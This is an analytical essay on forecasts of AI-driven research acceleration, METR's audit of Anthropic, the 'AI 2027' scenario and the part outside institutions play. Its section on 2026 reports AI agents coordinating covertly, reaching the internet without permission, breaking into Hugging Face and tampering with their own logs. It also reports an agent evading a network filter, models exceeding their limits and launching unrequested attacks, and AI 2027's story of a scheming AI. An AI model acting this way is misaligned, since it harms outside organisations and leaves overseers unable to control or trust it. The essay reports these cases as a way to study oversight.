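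The two figures probably come from different ways of reading the transcripts. Field and colleagues had Claude sort each transcript into a category for the second figure, whereas the first author identified the other themes by reading. The claim in the abstract is also looser. It would cover someone who expects labs to sell weakened versions and keep the strongest model for themselves, but that person could be placed in the nuanced group. Adding all six people in the nuanced group to the ten who expected internal deployment gives only 16, so at least one more person must come from outside those two groups, or one of the counts is wrong. Field and colleagues don't explain the difference. The firmer claim is that half of those with a clear answer expected internal deployment and a fifth expected public release.

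Their reasons are more informative than the totals. Twelve participants mentioned, as a reason to withhold a model, that releasing it would help competitors, and ten that a lab short of chips would rather use them for its own research. A former lab researcher guessed that $100,000 of compute might do research work worth $1 million in salaries. Ten mentioned money as a reason to release models. A start-up founder said the labs need to raise another $20 billion every year and show investors growing revenue. Both pressures have since been visible. Labs have kept selling strong models, while The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three further models between July and October 2026 without releasing them.

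Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and the 25 (14%) who agreed were probably more interested in the subject than the rest. They found seven by searching for papers on phrases such as "intelligence explosion" and eight through conference workshops, some of them on self-improving models. The other ten came through recommendations and contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers. They did ask for people who disagreed, and they make no claim about what AI researchers in general believe. So the fact that 20 of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks is weak evidence of what the field as a whole thinks.

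Before asking about internal deployment, the interviewers asked every participant about "AI 2027" and described the story to anyone who hadn't heard of it. Some of the participants' agreement with the scenario may therefore come from the scenario itself.

### Feeling faster and being faster

In early 2025, METR ran an experiment on whether people can tell how much AI helps them. Sixteen experienced open-source developers did 246 real tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, the tasks took them 19% longer with AI.

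None of them was there as a lab employee, and the tools are now long out of date. But like lab researchers answering a question about productivity, they were relying on their memory of how the work felt, and as a result they misjudged both the direction and the size of the effect.

METR repeated the experiment later in 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The original group now took about 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new group took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR (2026) regards these figures as probably a lower bound on the speedup, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Better tools make this kind of experiment harder to run, because the people who gain most from AI are the least willing to work without it.

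Surveys avoid that difficulty but bring back the original one. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 87 software engineers, how much AI increased their speed and, separately, the value of their work. For example, a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week works much faster, but the work gains little value if the dashboard hardly matters to the project. The median answer for speed was 3 times, and the medians for the three questions about value were between 1.4 and 2 times.

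The typical respondent recalled that AI raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025, reported a factor of 2 for March 2026 and expected 2.5 for March 2027. METR's original experiment, in which AI slowed developers down, took place close to March 2025. AI may have helped the respondents and slowed the developers because the two groups did different work, but the respondents may also have overestimated how much AI helped them at the time.

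METR's employees gave lower estimates of the value they got from AI than any other group in the survey. METR offers four possible reasons. Its staff know how far the developers in the experiment misjudged themselves, and may have corrected for that, or overcorrected. They may also do different work, or be less able to switch to the tasks at which AI is most useful. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. If it is right, people can learn to judge their own speed-up better, but from experiments rather than from using the tools more. Respondents who used AI most reported larger gains.

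METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The respondents were far from a random sample, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR advises labs that run such surveys to ask managers or productivity researchers, who are better placed to judge the value of the work.

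Anthropic surveyed its staff directly. In its review of the company's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the survey offered little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, its framing, its coarse questions and people's poor record on such questions.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked as an outside auditor at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. It interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal records of training compute, headcount, AI spending and the scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment for the work, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

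To measure progress, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's main finding that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though only on well-specified tasks, and wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

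The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it assumes one method of analysis. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across the alternatives METR tried. A result of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

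The cause of the acceleration is harder to determine than its size. METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the present acceleration, but it calls this very uncertain and thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025. One plausible cause is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI analyzed data on many companies' models and found that progress had sped up since 2023 on three of its four measures, and that reasoning models were the best explanation. These models improved two to three times as fast as the others. A lab's human researchers could produce such a gain by finding a better method without help from AI.

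METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next twelve months. It doesn't put much weight on this because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the eleven weeks as it got more detailed information.

Readers can't check most of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose the removals. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check but argues that publishing what drives the speed-up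 would give other developers a roadmap. An auditor is thus in much the same position as a former employee with a confidentiality agreement, able to share a judgement but not the grounds for it. METR could at least tell readers which conclusions depended on redacted evidence.

The best evidence that inside access matters is that it changed METR's own opinion. According to thezvi, the team did not expect to find substantial acceleration. After eleven weeks with the data, most of those who had worked on the project thought that Anthropic's pace had doubled, although some disagreement remained. They had studied AI's effect on productivity for longer than almost anyone. They changed their minds because of information that people outside the company didn't have, some of it about unreleased models. thezvi notes that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can still argue that its pace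 jumped once and otherwise stayed the same.

Anthropic's own researchers had reached an estimate close to METR's some months earlier. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a report the company wrote in August. The public version called the gain from AI significant but less than a doubling. The private version, which METR was able to read, gave a central estimate just below 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2x plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97x from one of the company's main indicators.

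By those numbers, the public wording was true but misleading. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which gave it a reason to impress investors, but it also preferred not to cross its own threshold, which gave it a reason to play down its progress. Readers therefore can't assume that a lab's bias always leads it to exaggerate.

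### Twelve times per person, twice per company

In October 2026, Anthropic's employees gave a much higher number. The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives 12 as the top of the range instead of the average, and reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't produce an equal gain for the company.

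The employees could be right about themselves and the company could still be moving only twice as fast, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that staff work takes up two thirds of the time of a typical research project, and that the project spends the remaining third waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the staff 12 times faster but the waiting takes as long as before, the project needs

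1/3 + (2/3)/12 ≈ 0.39

of its old time, and research on algorithms runs about 2.6 times faster. On the even split between algorithms and compute in "AI 2027", the company's overall pace is then (1 + 2.6)/2, or about 1.8 times the old one.

METR's figures give nearly the same result. If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. This match shows that 12 and 2 can be consistent, but it isn't evidence that the invented two thirds is correct, because a different share would have given a different answer.

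By the same calculation, the speedup that staff report in polls can double while the company's pace hardly changes. If staff work 6 times faster, research on algorithms runs 2.25 times faster and the company about 1.6 times faster. If staff work 12 times faster, the company's speedup rises only to 1.8 times. So if employees felt twice as productive as in the summer, the company would be moving only about a tenth faster.

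The two quantities differ for several other reasons. METR suspects that people who get a fast tool take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped, and counting the time those tasks would have taken without the tool would inflate the gain. Running ten times as many experiments doesn't produce ten times as many good ideas, since researchers test their most promising ideas first. A company's progress also depends on decisions that no individual can speed up alone, such as when to start a large training run.

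| Who estimated it | Date | What they estimated | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers in METR's experiment, by their own impression | Early 2025 | Speed on their own tasks | About 1.25 |
| The same developers, as METR measured them | Early 2025 | Speed on their own tasks | About 0.84 |
| Technical workers in METR's survey | February to April 2026 | Own speed | 3 |
| The same workers | February to April 2026 | Value of their own work | 1.4 to 2 |
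| Anthropic staff, in Slack polls | October 2026 | Own productivity | About 12 |
| Anthropic, in the private version of its report | August 2026 | Pace of the company's research | Just below 2 |
| METR, after its assessment | October 2026 | Pace of the company's progress on well-specified tasks, from all causes | About 2 (1.3 to 3) |

The people who came close to METR's figure were a few specialists at Anthropic whose job was to measure the speed-up. METR worked most closely with two of them and describes them as probably the company's best-informed researchers on the question. Ordinary researchers who used the model every day were off by a factor of six, if the figure of 12 describes the company. Former employees who rely on their memory of how fast the work felt are in the same position as those ordinary researchers, however senior they were.

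### How the dates in "AI 2027" moved

Kokotajlo and his co-authors have publicly revised their dates several times, so readers can see what changed their minds. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the part of "AI 2027" that covered 2025. By its count, progress on the quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the other predictions were on schedule. At that pace from publication in April 2025, the superhuman coder would arrive in March 2028, after about 35 months instead of the scenario's 23. The project was grading its own work, but this matters less than it did with the 2021 essay because the result was unflattering.

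By then they had already moved their dates back. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when "AI 2027" appeared, and by November 2025 he was saying "around 2030". In December the group published a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than their April model had, mainly because they had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before that point.

In hindsight, the AI Futures Project lost confidence in early speed-ups at an unlucky time, since METR dates the acceleration at Anthropic from October 2025. The revision was reasonable given what the public knew, because the METR experiment had shown AI slowing developers down and the year's benchmark results had come in behind the scenario. It may even have been correct about the causes at the time, as METR thinks that much of the acceleration in late 2025 came from something other than AI. But staff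 who had seen the new models' scores had evidence on this question that the project's most prominent former insider lacked.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead moved their median dates for fully automated coding about a year and a half earlier, to mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland. Kokotajlo's date was almost back to where it had been a year before. He and Lifland had shifted their dates in the same direction each time, though only one of them had worked at a lab, as one would expect if both were reacting to the same public evidence.

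METR's report in November 2026 persuaded many people to shorten their timelines further. thezvi calls a doubling of the pace "several months ahead of the AI 2027 timeline". Whether it is ahead depends on how the figures are converted, because the speed-ups in "AI 2027" cover only algorithms, while METR's doubling covers overall progress. An overall doubling requires a threefold speed-up on algorithms, which OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional company, reaches in January 2027. If AI caused all of Anthropic's acceleration, Anthropic reached that speed-up in October 2026, three months early. If AI caused 80% of it, the speed-up on algorithms was about 2.6, roughly where OpenBrain would be in October 2026, so the scenario is on schedule.

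METR's wider range allows much more than that. If the 80% share stays the same, an overall factor of 1.3 corresponds to OpenBrain's position in early 2026, and a factor of 3 to its position in March 2027. The real world could thus be more than half a year behind the story or about five months ahead of it. These conversions also assume that research goes twice as fast when a benchmark index rises twice as fast, which nobody has shown. Much of what OpenBrain automates after coding is messy work that is harder to define. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR itself worries the gain may apply only to tasks a computer can grade, and not to messy work of this kind.

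Even so, a scenario that its authors had half abandoned turned out to describe late 2026 better than their revised forecasts did. They wrote it a year after Kokotajlo left OpenAI. Its speed-up of 1.5 for early 2026 can't have come from what he had seen there, since the tools that produce such a speed-up didn't exist in April 2024. He may have brought with him the expectation that labs would use their AI on their own research first, and that this would succeed. That expectation held up, but his knowledge of how fast a lab's research was moving went out of date within about 18 months, because METR's figures show the pace changing by then.

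For current employees, the same knowledge seems to last for months. thezvi traces Anthropic's published estimates from at least 1.5 in the documentation for Opus 5.5, released in September, through about 1.7 in the documentation for Haiku 5.5, to METR's 1.9 in November. The rise from 1.7 came from adding unreleased models to the data, so someone who left Anthropic in the summer would already have lacked the newest data. Coxon resigned in September 2026, recently enough to be a better source on this question than Kokotajlo, who resigned in 2024, although Coxon published a warning and not an estimate.

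### The record of outside forecasters

The insiders' case also depends on how well people without lab jobs forecast, and on benchmarks they have mostly done worse. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for experts in various fields and for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on short-term questions. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in the summer of 2025.

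The institute now surveys a panel regularly. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Experts had already seen three years of surprises by then, so the 2022 result wasn't an isolated case of bad luck.

"AI 2027" did better than the superforecasters. It forecast progress in 2025 that turned out to be about a third slower, whereas they had given a 1-in-43 chance to something that happened. But lab experience is only one difference between the two groups. The "AI 2027" team had spent years on the subject, believed in the feedback loop, and took trendlines seriously, and Lifland had done all of this without a lab job. Knowing the field well did not guarantee a better answer on research automation either. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of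 the outsiders best placed to judge, expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi. METR's central figure was well above that range.

Benchmark forecasts are also easier to score than forecasts of research automation. Someone can be wrong about the Mathematical Olympiad and right that AI will take decades to run a research programme, because an exam has short questions with answers that anyone can check. METR's index has the same weakness, so forecasters who expected a slow takeoff could still be right about what happens beyond well-specified tasks.

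Outsiders can make better forecasts with the data labs now publish. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's data on how much of its research Claude leads. He projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research would plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. The main risk in his forecast is that Claude's share, which has risen quickly, may stop rising when only the hardest work is left. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace and of where it stands against its safety policy. Depending on how much the company leaves in, outside forecasters may soon have better figures for the research speed-up than any former employee could remember.

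## Rival companies, governments and other outside institutions

An AI lab depends on planning authorities to approve its data centres, suppliers to sell it chips, investors to pay for them, and courts not to order it to stop. Critics say takeoff scenarios keep these outsiders, along with legislatures, allies, markets, newspapers and voters, in the background while one clear leader decides the outcome. If outsiders mostly slow companies down, leaving them out makes a takeoff look faster, and more dependent on one company, than it would be.

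The "AI 2027" team adds to the problem by always writing down the most likely next step. Suppose ten outside bodies could each seriously delay a lab, and each has a 10% chance of doing so. Each will most likely do nothing, so a writer who considers them one at a time will have all ten do nothing. Yet if they act independently, the chance that at least one intervenes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The numbers are invented, but a story built from the most likely step at each point will tend to contain too few surprises from outside.

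### Outside bodies in "AI 2027"

AI 2027 gives outsiders more to do than its critics suggest. The table lists the points where someone outside OpenBrain acts, or could have acted, and whether the story would have gone differently without them.

| Outside body | What it does in the story | Effect on the course of events |
|---|---|---|
| China's leaders and spies | Merge the country's AI research and steal Agent-2 | Changes it: DeepCent stays close enough to make any pause look dangerous |
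| American rivals | Release competing models and lobby for rules against OpenBrain | Reacts: OpenBrain answers with a public release |
| Outside testers | Find that Agent-3-mini could help amateurs make a bioweapon | None: the release goes ahead |
| Britain and the European Union | Never see the best models | None |
| *New York Times* | Publishes the leaked memo | Changes it: the Oversight Committee follows |
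| Congress | Sends subpoenas and later pays displaced workers | Reacts |
| Foreign governments | Hold summits that demand a pause | None |
| White House | Puts officials on the committee that runs OpenBrain | Changes it |
| American public | Turns against AI | Changes it in the slowdown ending only |
| Outside safety researchers | Help to expose Agent-4 | Changes it in the slowdown ending |
| White House and five rivals | Agree on the forced sale of the rivals' compute | Changes it in the slowdown ending |
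| China's diplomats | Offer to negotiate a pause | None: the United States refuses |
| Courts | Nothing | None |

Six of the thirteen outside institutions in *AI 2027* change the course of events, but only the Chinese government matters for most of the story. In mid-2026 the Chinese company DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain, and after China steals Agent-2 it is two months behind. Without the theft, OpenBrain's leaders would lose their best argument for continuing to use Agent-4.

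In AI 2027, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, China can speed up the race but can't end it. Its diplomats seek an arms control treaty in August 2027 without success. In the race ending, Chinese safety researchers frighten the General Secretary so badly that he offers large concessions in return for a pause. Most Americans want their government to negotiate, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop when he is winning, and he agrees with them.

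The American government gets several chances to take control. In February 2027 a staffer gives the President a memo with options up to full nationalisation, but his advisers from the tech industry talk him out of it. In May, OpenBrain's contract with the military brings in security clearances, and the company sidelines or dismisses some employees who sympathise with AI safety, fearing they might become whistleblowers. This makes a leak less likely, although only a leak later persuades the government to act. In October the White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but gives up after the staff protest, and the employees get more out of the White House that month than Congress does.

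The leak may only have caused the committee to be formed sooner, since officials were already nervous about the speed of progress and the company's power. The text doesn't show how the officials on the committee voted, so readers can't tell whether the government or the company settled the 6–4 decision. In the slowdown ending, Kokotajlo and colleagues give "immense public pressure" as one reason for the vote, alongside the members' own fear of the AI. The public is just as angry in the race ending, but its anger achieves nothing.

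The authors explain why courts play no part in the story. They admit that seizing the data centres of unwilling rivals would be a "huge political and legal nightmare", so the President instead offers the rivals' leaders places in the merged project. In return, the leaders accept token payments and don't sue. Shareholders and customers could still go to court, but nobody in the story does.

Outsiders also restrain the committee once without intervening. During the 2028 election campaign, the committee must decide who may use Safer-3, which could be the best campaign adviser in the world. It gives both main parties equal access, partly because it expects Congress, the public and the courts to react badly to anything else, and partly because someone might leak. Much of the influence that institutions have over companies works this way, through lawyers and managers who avoid conflicts before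 they start. The table lists visible interventions, so it leaves this influence out, and the story contains very little of it before 2028.

### Aschenbrenner's government project

"Situational Awareness" gives government a much larger part. Aschenbrenner expects the labs to join a national project more or less voluntarily, Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and democratic allies to form a coalition around it. The project changes the course of events by taking the main decisions away from the labs. But every outside body in the scenario cooperates. No judge blocks a power plant, no state refuses a permit, and no opponent of the project wins an election.

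*The AI guys meet national security*, an essay published about a week after Aschenbrenner's, criticises his forecast on political grounds. Its author claims expertise in American politics but not in the technical limits of AI. Building Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar clusters, and the power plants to run them, would require permits and environmental approval and raise antitrust questions. The essay accuses him of imagining a "political singularity" in which the ordinary rules of a polarised country stop applying by about 2027.

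Energy is the essay's main example. Aschenbrenner wants to power the clusters with natural gas and dismisses the likely objections as "well-intentioned but rigid climate commitments". He argues that if America insists on these commitments, the data centres will go to the Middle East instead. That argument gives politicians a reason to waive the rules, but it doesn't show that they would, or that people living next to the new gas plants would allow the plants to be built.

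The essay also calls it odd for someone who expects an unrecognisable world within a few years to worry about something as conventional as Chinese power. Aschenbrenner is selective about which of today's institutions survive the takeoff, keeping great-power rivalry but not planning law or climate policy.

Aschenbrenner's view has some historical support. The Manhattan Project built an atomic bomb in about three years, and in March 2020 many governments closed much of their economies within weeks. But officials could see the war and the epidemic. Aschenbrenner's project depends on the government noticing what the labs are doing in time to take them over, whereas in "AI 2027" most of the government doesn't notice until a newspaper prints the memo. The story of OpenBrain's secret lead is less likely if outsiders can see a takeoff coming, but if they can't, Aschenbrenner's project probably starts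 too late.

### The rival picture: AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out the fullest alternative in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly, but over decades and under human control. They separate the invention of new methods from product development, adoption and diffusion through the economy as firms reorganise, and argue that each stage has its own speed limit. Even when a better model appears quickly, a hospital still has to find out whether it is safe, who is liable when it fails and how staff should work with it.

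Factory owners gained little from electric motors at first, because they installed them in buildings designed for steam engines. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned the buildings and the work. Regulators can also reverse adoption. California suspended the permits of the driverless taxi company Cruise in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the taxis a year later, while Waymo, a more careful competitor, kept expanding.

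In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, having the best models gives a company little control over the world, because power comes from using the models, and that requires the consent of many other people. They would expect OpenBrain to spend 2027 negotiating with banks, hospitals and insurers.

This argument doesn't apply to part of "AI 2027", because OpenBrain uses its AI mainly on its own research, where nobody outside has to adopt anything. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the outside world limits invention too, since AI systems will have to learn many skills from slow and expensive experience in real settings. Kokotajlo and colleagues partly agree once their story moves beyond the lab. New medicines pass through the American drug regulator at "unprecedented (but still excruciatingly slow) speed", and robot factories multiply only after the American and Chinese governments create special economic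 zones where the usual rules don't apply. Whether outside institutions keep slowing AI therefore depends on whether governments choose to lift the rules, and in "AI 2027" they do so because they fear each other.

Late in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a statement of common ground with several of the "AI 2027" authors in the magazine *Asterisk*. Both sides agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until someone builds strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. They agreed that AI should not control critical systems and that outside audits and public reporting are useful. They also agreed that governments should learn to follow what the industry is doing and watch for a secret intelligence explosion, which both sides thought would be bad.

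The two sides still disagree mostly about whether strong AGI is near. Narayanan and Kapoor have not accepted that a company could race ahead in secret, but they think it is worth guarding against. Kokotajlo and his colleagues want institutions to be strong enough to set the pace, though they have not accepted that institutions will do so.

### The defence from secrecy and speed

"AI 2027" deliberately gives Congress and the courts little power over OpenBrain. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that both are too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed to stop the company. The White House is "basically the only actor" that can, so OpenBrain takes care to keep it friendly. A friendly White House can also cut red tape, help with security, override state laws and hold back competitors.

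People who have no part in the scenario now make a similar argument. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that the most important data exist only inside the companies. Labs use new systems internally first, so a lab could automate much of its research without anyone outside seeing it. The paper's co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as well as Hinton and Bengio. Existing reporting laws either cover internal use poorly or don't specify which figures companies must report.

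They also estimate that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, if returns to research stay as high as some historical data suggest and nothing else gets in the way. A lab would then make as much progress in about five weeks as it makes in a year today. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models in August 2026. If a second law took as long, a lab could make more than fifty years' worth of progress at today's pace before the law was enforceable, if that much progress were possible.

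Secrecy is a stronger part of this defence than speed. Outsiders can act quickly when they know what is happening and someone has the standing to ask. An American judge can issue a temporary restraining order within days, and in the story the White House sets up its committee in the same month as the leak. But a judge can't stop a training run if no plaintiff knows about it.

How much AI companies can keep secret depends on policy. Chan and colleagues propose that companies report standard figures to governments and independent auditors, including the share of research contributions that come from AI, the pace of progress, and incidents involving internal models. They want governments to prepare these requirements in advance and activate them as evidence arrives. A government with such rules in force by early 2027 would know about Agent-2 without a whistleblower.

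Chan and colleagues also argue that checks on power work only while nobody can "vastly out-think and out-execute the others". If an intelligence explosion gave one company or state that ability, the courts and the press might know what it was doing and still be unable to stop it. In the race ending of "AI 2027", this happens around the end of 2027, after which senior officials depend on Agent-5 for advice. Chan and colleagues don't think this outcome is inevitable, since the technology could spread to other companies and countries quickly enough to preserve a balance of power.

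### One leader or several

AI 2027 puts OpenBrain in the lead from its first pages, with rivals three to nine months behind. Among real models, Epoch AI counted 17 changes of leader between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

The count doesn't show that the labs really overtook each other 17 times. Suppose company B is always five weeks behind company A, and each releases its best model every 16 weeks, with B's releases falling halfway between A's. Eight weeks after A's release, B publishes a model that matches what A had in its lab five weeks earlier. That model is three weeks ahead of A's last release, so B takes first place until A releases again. The public lead changes every eight weeks, even though A's lab stays five weeks ahead throughout.

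The count does limit how large the lead can be. If B takes first place seven weeks after A's last release, B must be less than seven weeks behind, provided that both improve at the same pace and release their best work. A lead of three months, the smallest that OpenBrain could have when "AI 2027" begins, doesn't fit a typical stay of seven weeks in first place. But public rankings can't rule out such a lead, because the leader may be holding back its best models, as OpenBrain does and as Anthropic has done with the three models it finished after July 2026.

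Critics also think leads shrink because ideas spread when researchers move between labs, publish their results and talk to each other at parties. AI 2027 includes leaks of this kind. OpenBrain's employees share houses with people from other AI companies, and many of its secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation. Yet in July 2027 its American rivals release models that only approach what OpenBrain had in January, while the Chinese company DeepCent is two months behind in August. The rivals' unreleased models may be better than the ones they sell, but it's still strange that spying helps DeepCent so much more than informal leaks help the American companies.

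Kokotajlo has moved partway towards the critics. He has said that the race was closer than he had realised, and that he counts this against "AI 2027". He still thinks one company could plausibly lead by a couple of months in a few years, because unusually close races tend to open up again. That lead would be shorter than the three to nine months OpenBrain starts with. His team's tabletop exercises treat the leading companies separately instead of merging them into one OpenBrain.

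### What outsiders changed in 2026

"AI 2027" places coding automation and China's awakening to AI in 2026. Outside institutions intervened more that year than the scenario describes, but their interventions mostly changed what labs disclosed, and much less often what they built.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, had the clearest effect, though it had no authority over anyone. In July about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to be taking cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI discovered four days later, on 20 July, that its agents were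 probably responsible. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks.

Outside auditors gained access to AI companies without gaining control over them. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and corrected the public account of how fast the company was moving, and the visible result was a promise of another report. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Their chief executives made this commitment voluntarily and could withdraw it.

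Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, whereas its fictional counterpart never sees OpenBrain's internal models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that, with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off, the model carried out attacks that nobody had asked for in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model. The institute published the results on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model. OpenAI may have learned the results earlier, but it had already restricted the model's cybersecurity abilities based on its own assessment, so the tests deserve little credit for the restrictions.

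State AI laws have mainly required disclosure. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but the law does not let the state stop a training run. New York's equivalent does not take effect until January 2027.

The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information about general-purpose models, test them, order a company to withdraw one and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The law was already having some effect in 2025, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the voluntary code of practice that accompanies it, though Meta refused. However, the rules mainly cover models that companies offer in Europe. In a footnote to "AI 2027", Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that the EU knows little about OpenBrain's best models because OpenBrain hasn't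 released them there. A real lab could avoid the rules in the same way, by keeping a model for its own researchers.

On 29 September President Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised outside evaluators about two weeks before, so the accord seems to have added little in their case. In the story, the White House also acts in autumn, a year later, but it puts its own officials on the committee and gives them votes.

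### Decisions the companies took themselves

The largest interruptions of 2026 were the companies' own decisions, not orders from a regulator, which supports the scenarios' focus on what happens inside a lab. Besides the two-week pause, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, after an agent in training got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, OpenAI stopped other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported a few days later that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within the limits it was given in internal tests. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks after its own models had broken into outside organisations.

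Yet these companies behaved better than OpenBrain, whose leaders hesitate to shelve Agent-4 because a rival is two months behind. OpenAI faced closer competition but still shelved a model and stopped work on others. This counts against the assumption that a lab under competitive pressure will always continue development.

OpenAI's pause is only moderate evidence, because its choice was easier than OpenBrain's. OpenAI's agents had visibly broken rules, in one case by attacking another company, whereas the evidence against Agent-4 consists of odd test results with innocent explanations. The public already knew about the July attack, so carrying on would have harmed OpenAI more than it would have harmed OpenBrain in September 2027. A pause lasting weeks also gives up much less progress when AI has roughly doubled a company's pace than when it has multiplied the pace of algorithmic research by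 50.

The companies' decisions are also hard to separate from outside pressure. OpenAI decided on its August pause itself, but only after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. "AI 2027" follows the same sequence in October 2027, when the memo becomes public and the committee then votes. Whether insiders or outsiders seem to decide may depend on whether readers look at who signed the order or why they signed it.

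### The scenarios in politics

When outsiders read a scenario in which they learn too late, that scenario becomes a little less likely. Both works reached people in government, although their influence is hard to measure. In November 2024, five months after "Situational Awareness" appeared, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. This is close to what Aschenbrenner had predicted, but the commission had worried about Chinese technology for years and might have recommended the same thing without him.

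The best-known reader of "AI 2027" is Vice President J. D. Vance. In a May 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*, who had recently interviewed Kokotajlo, Vance mentioned that he had read Kokotajlo's paper. He was worried about some effects of AI but expected smaller job losses than many people feared, and he thought the Pope was better placed than the American government to give moral leadership on the subject. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well, and Americans could then end up at the mercy of Chinese AI.

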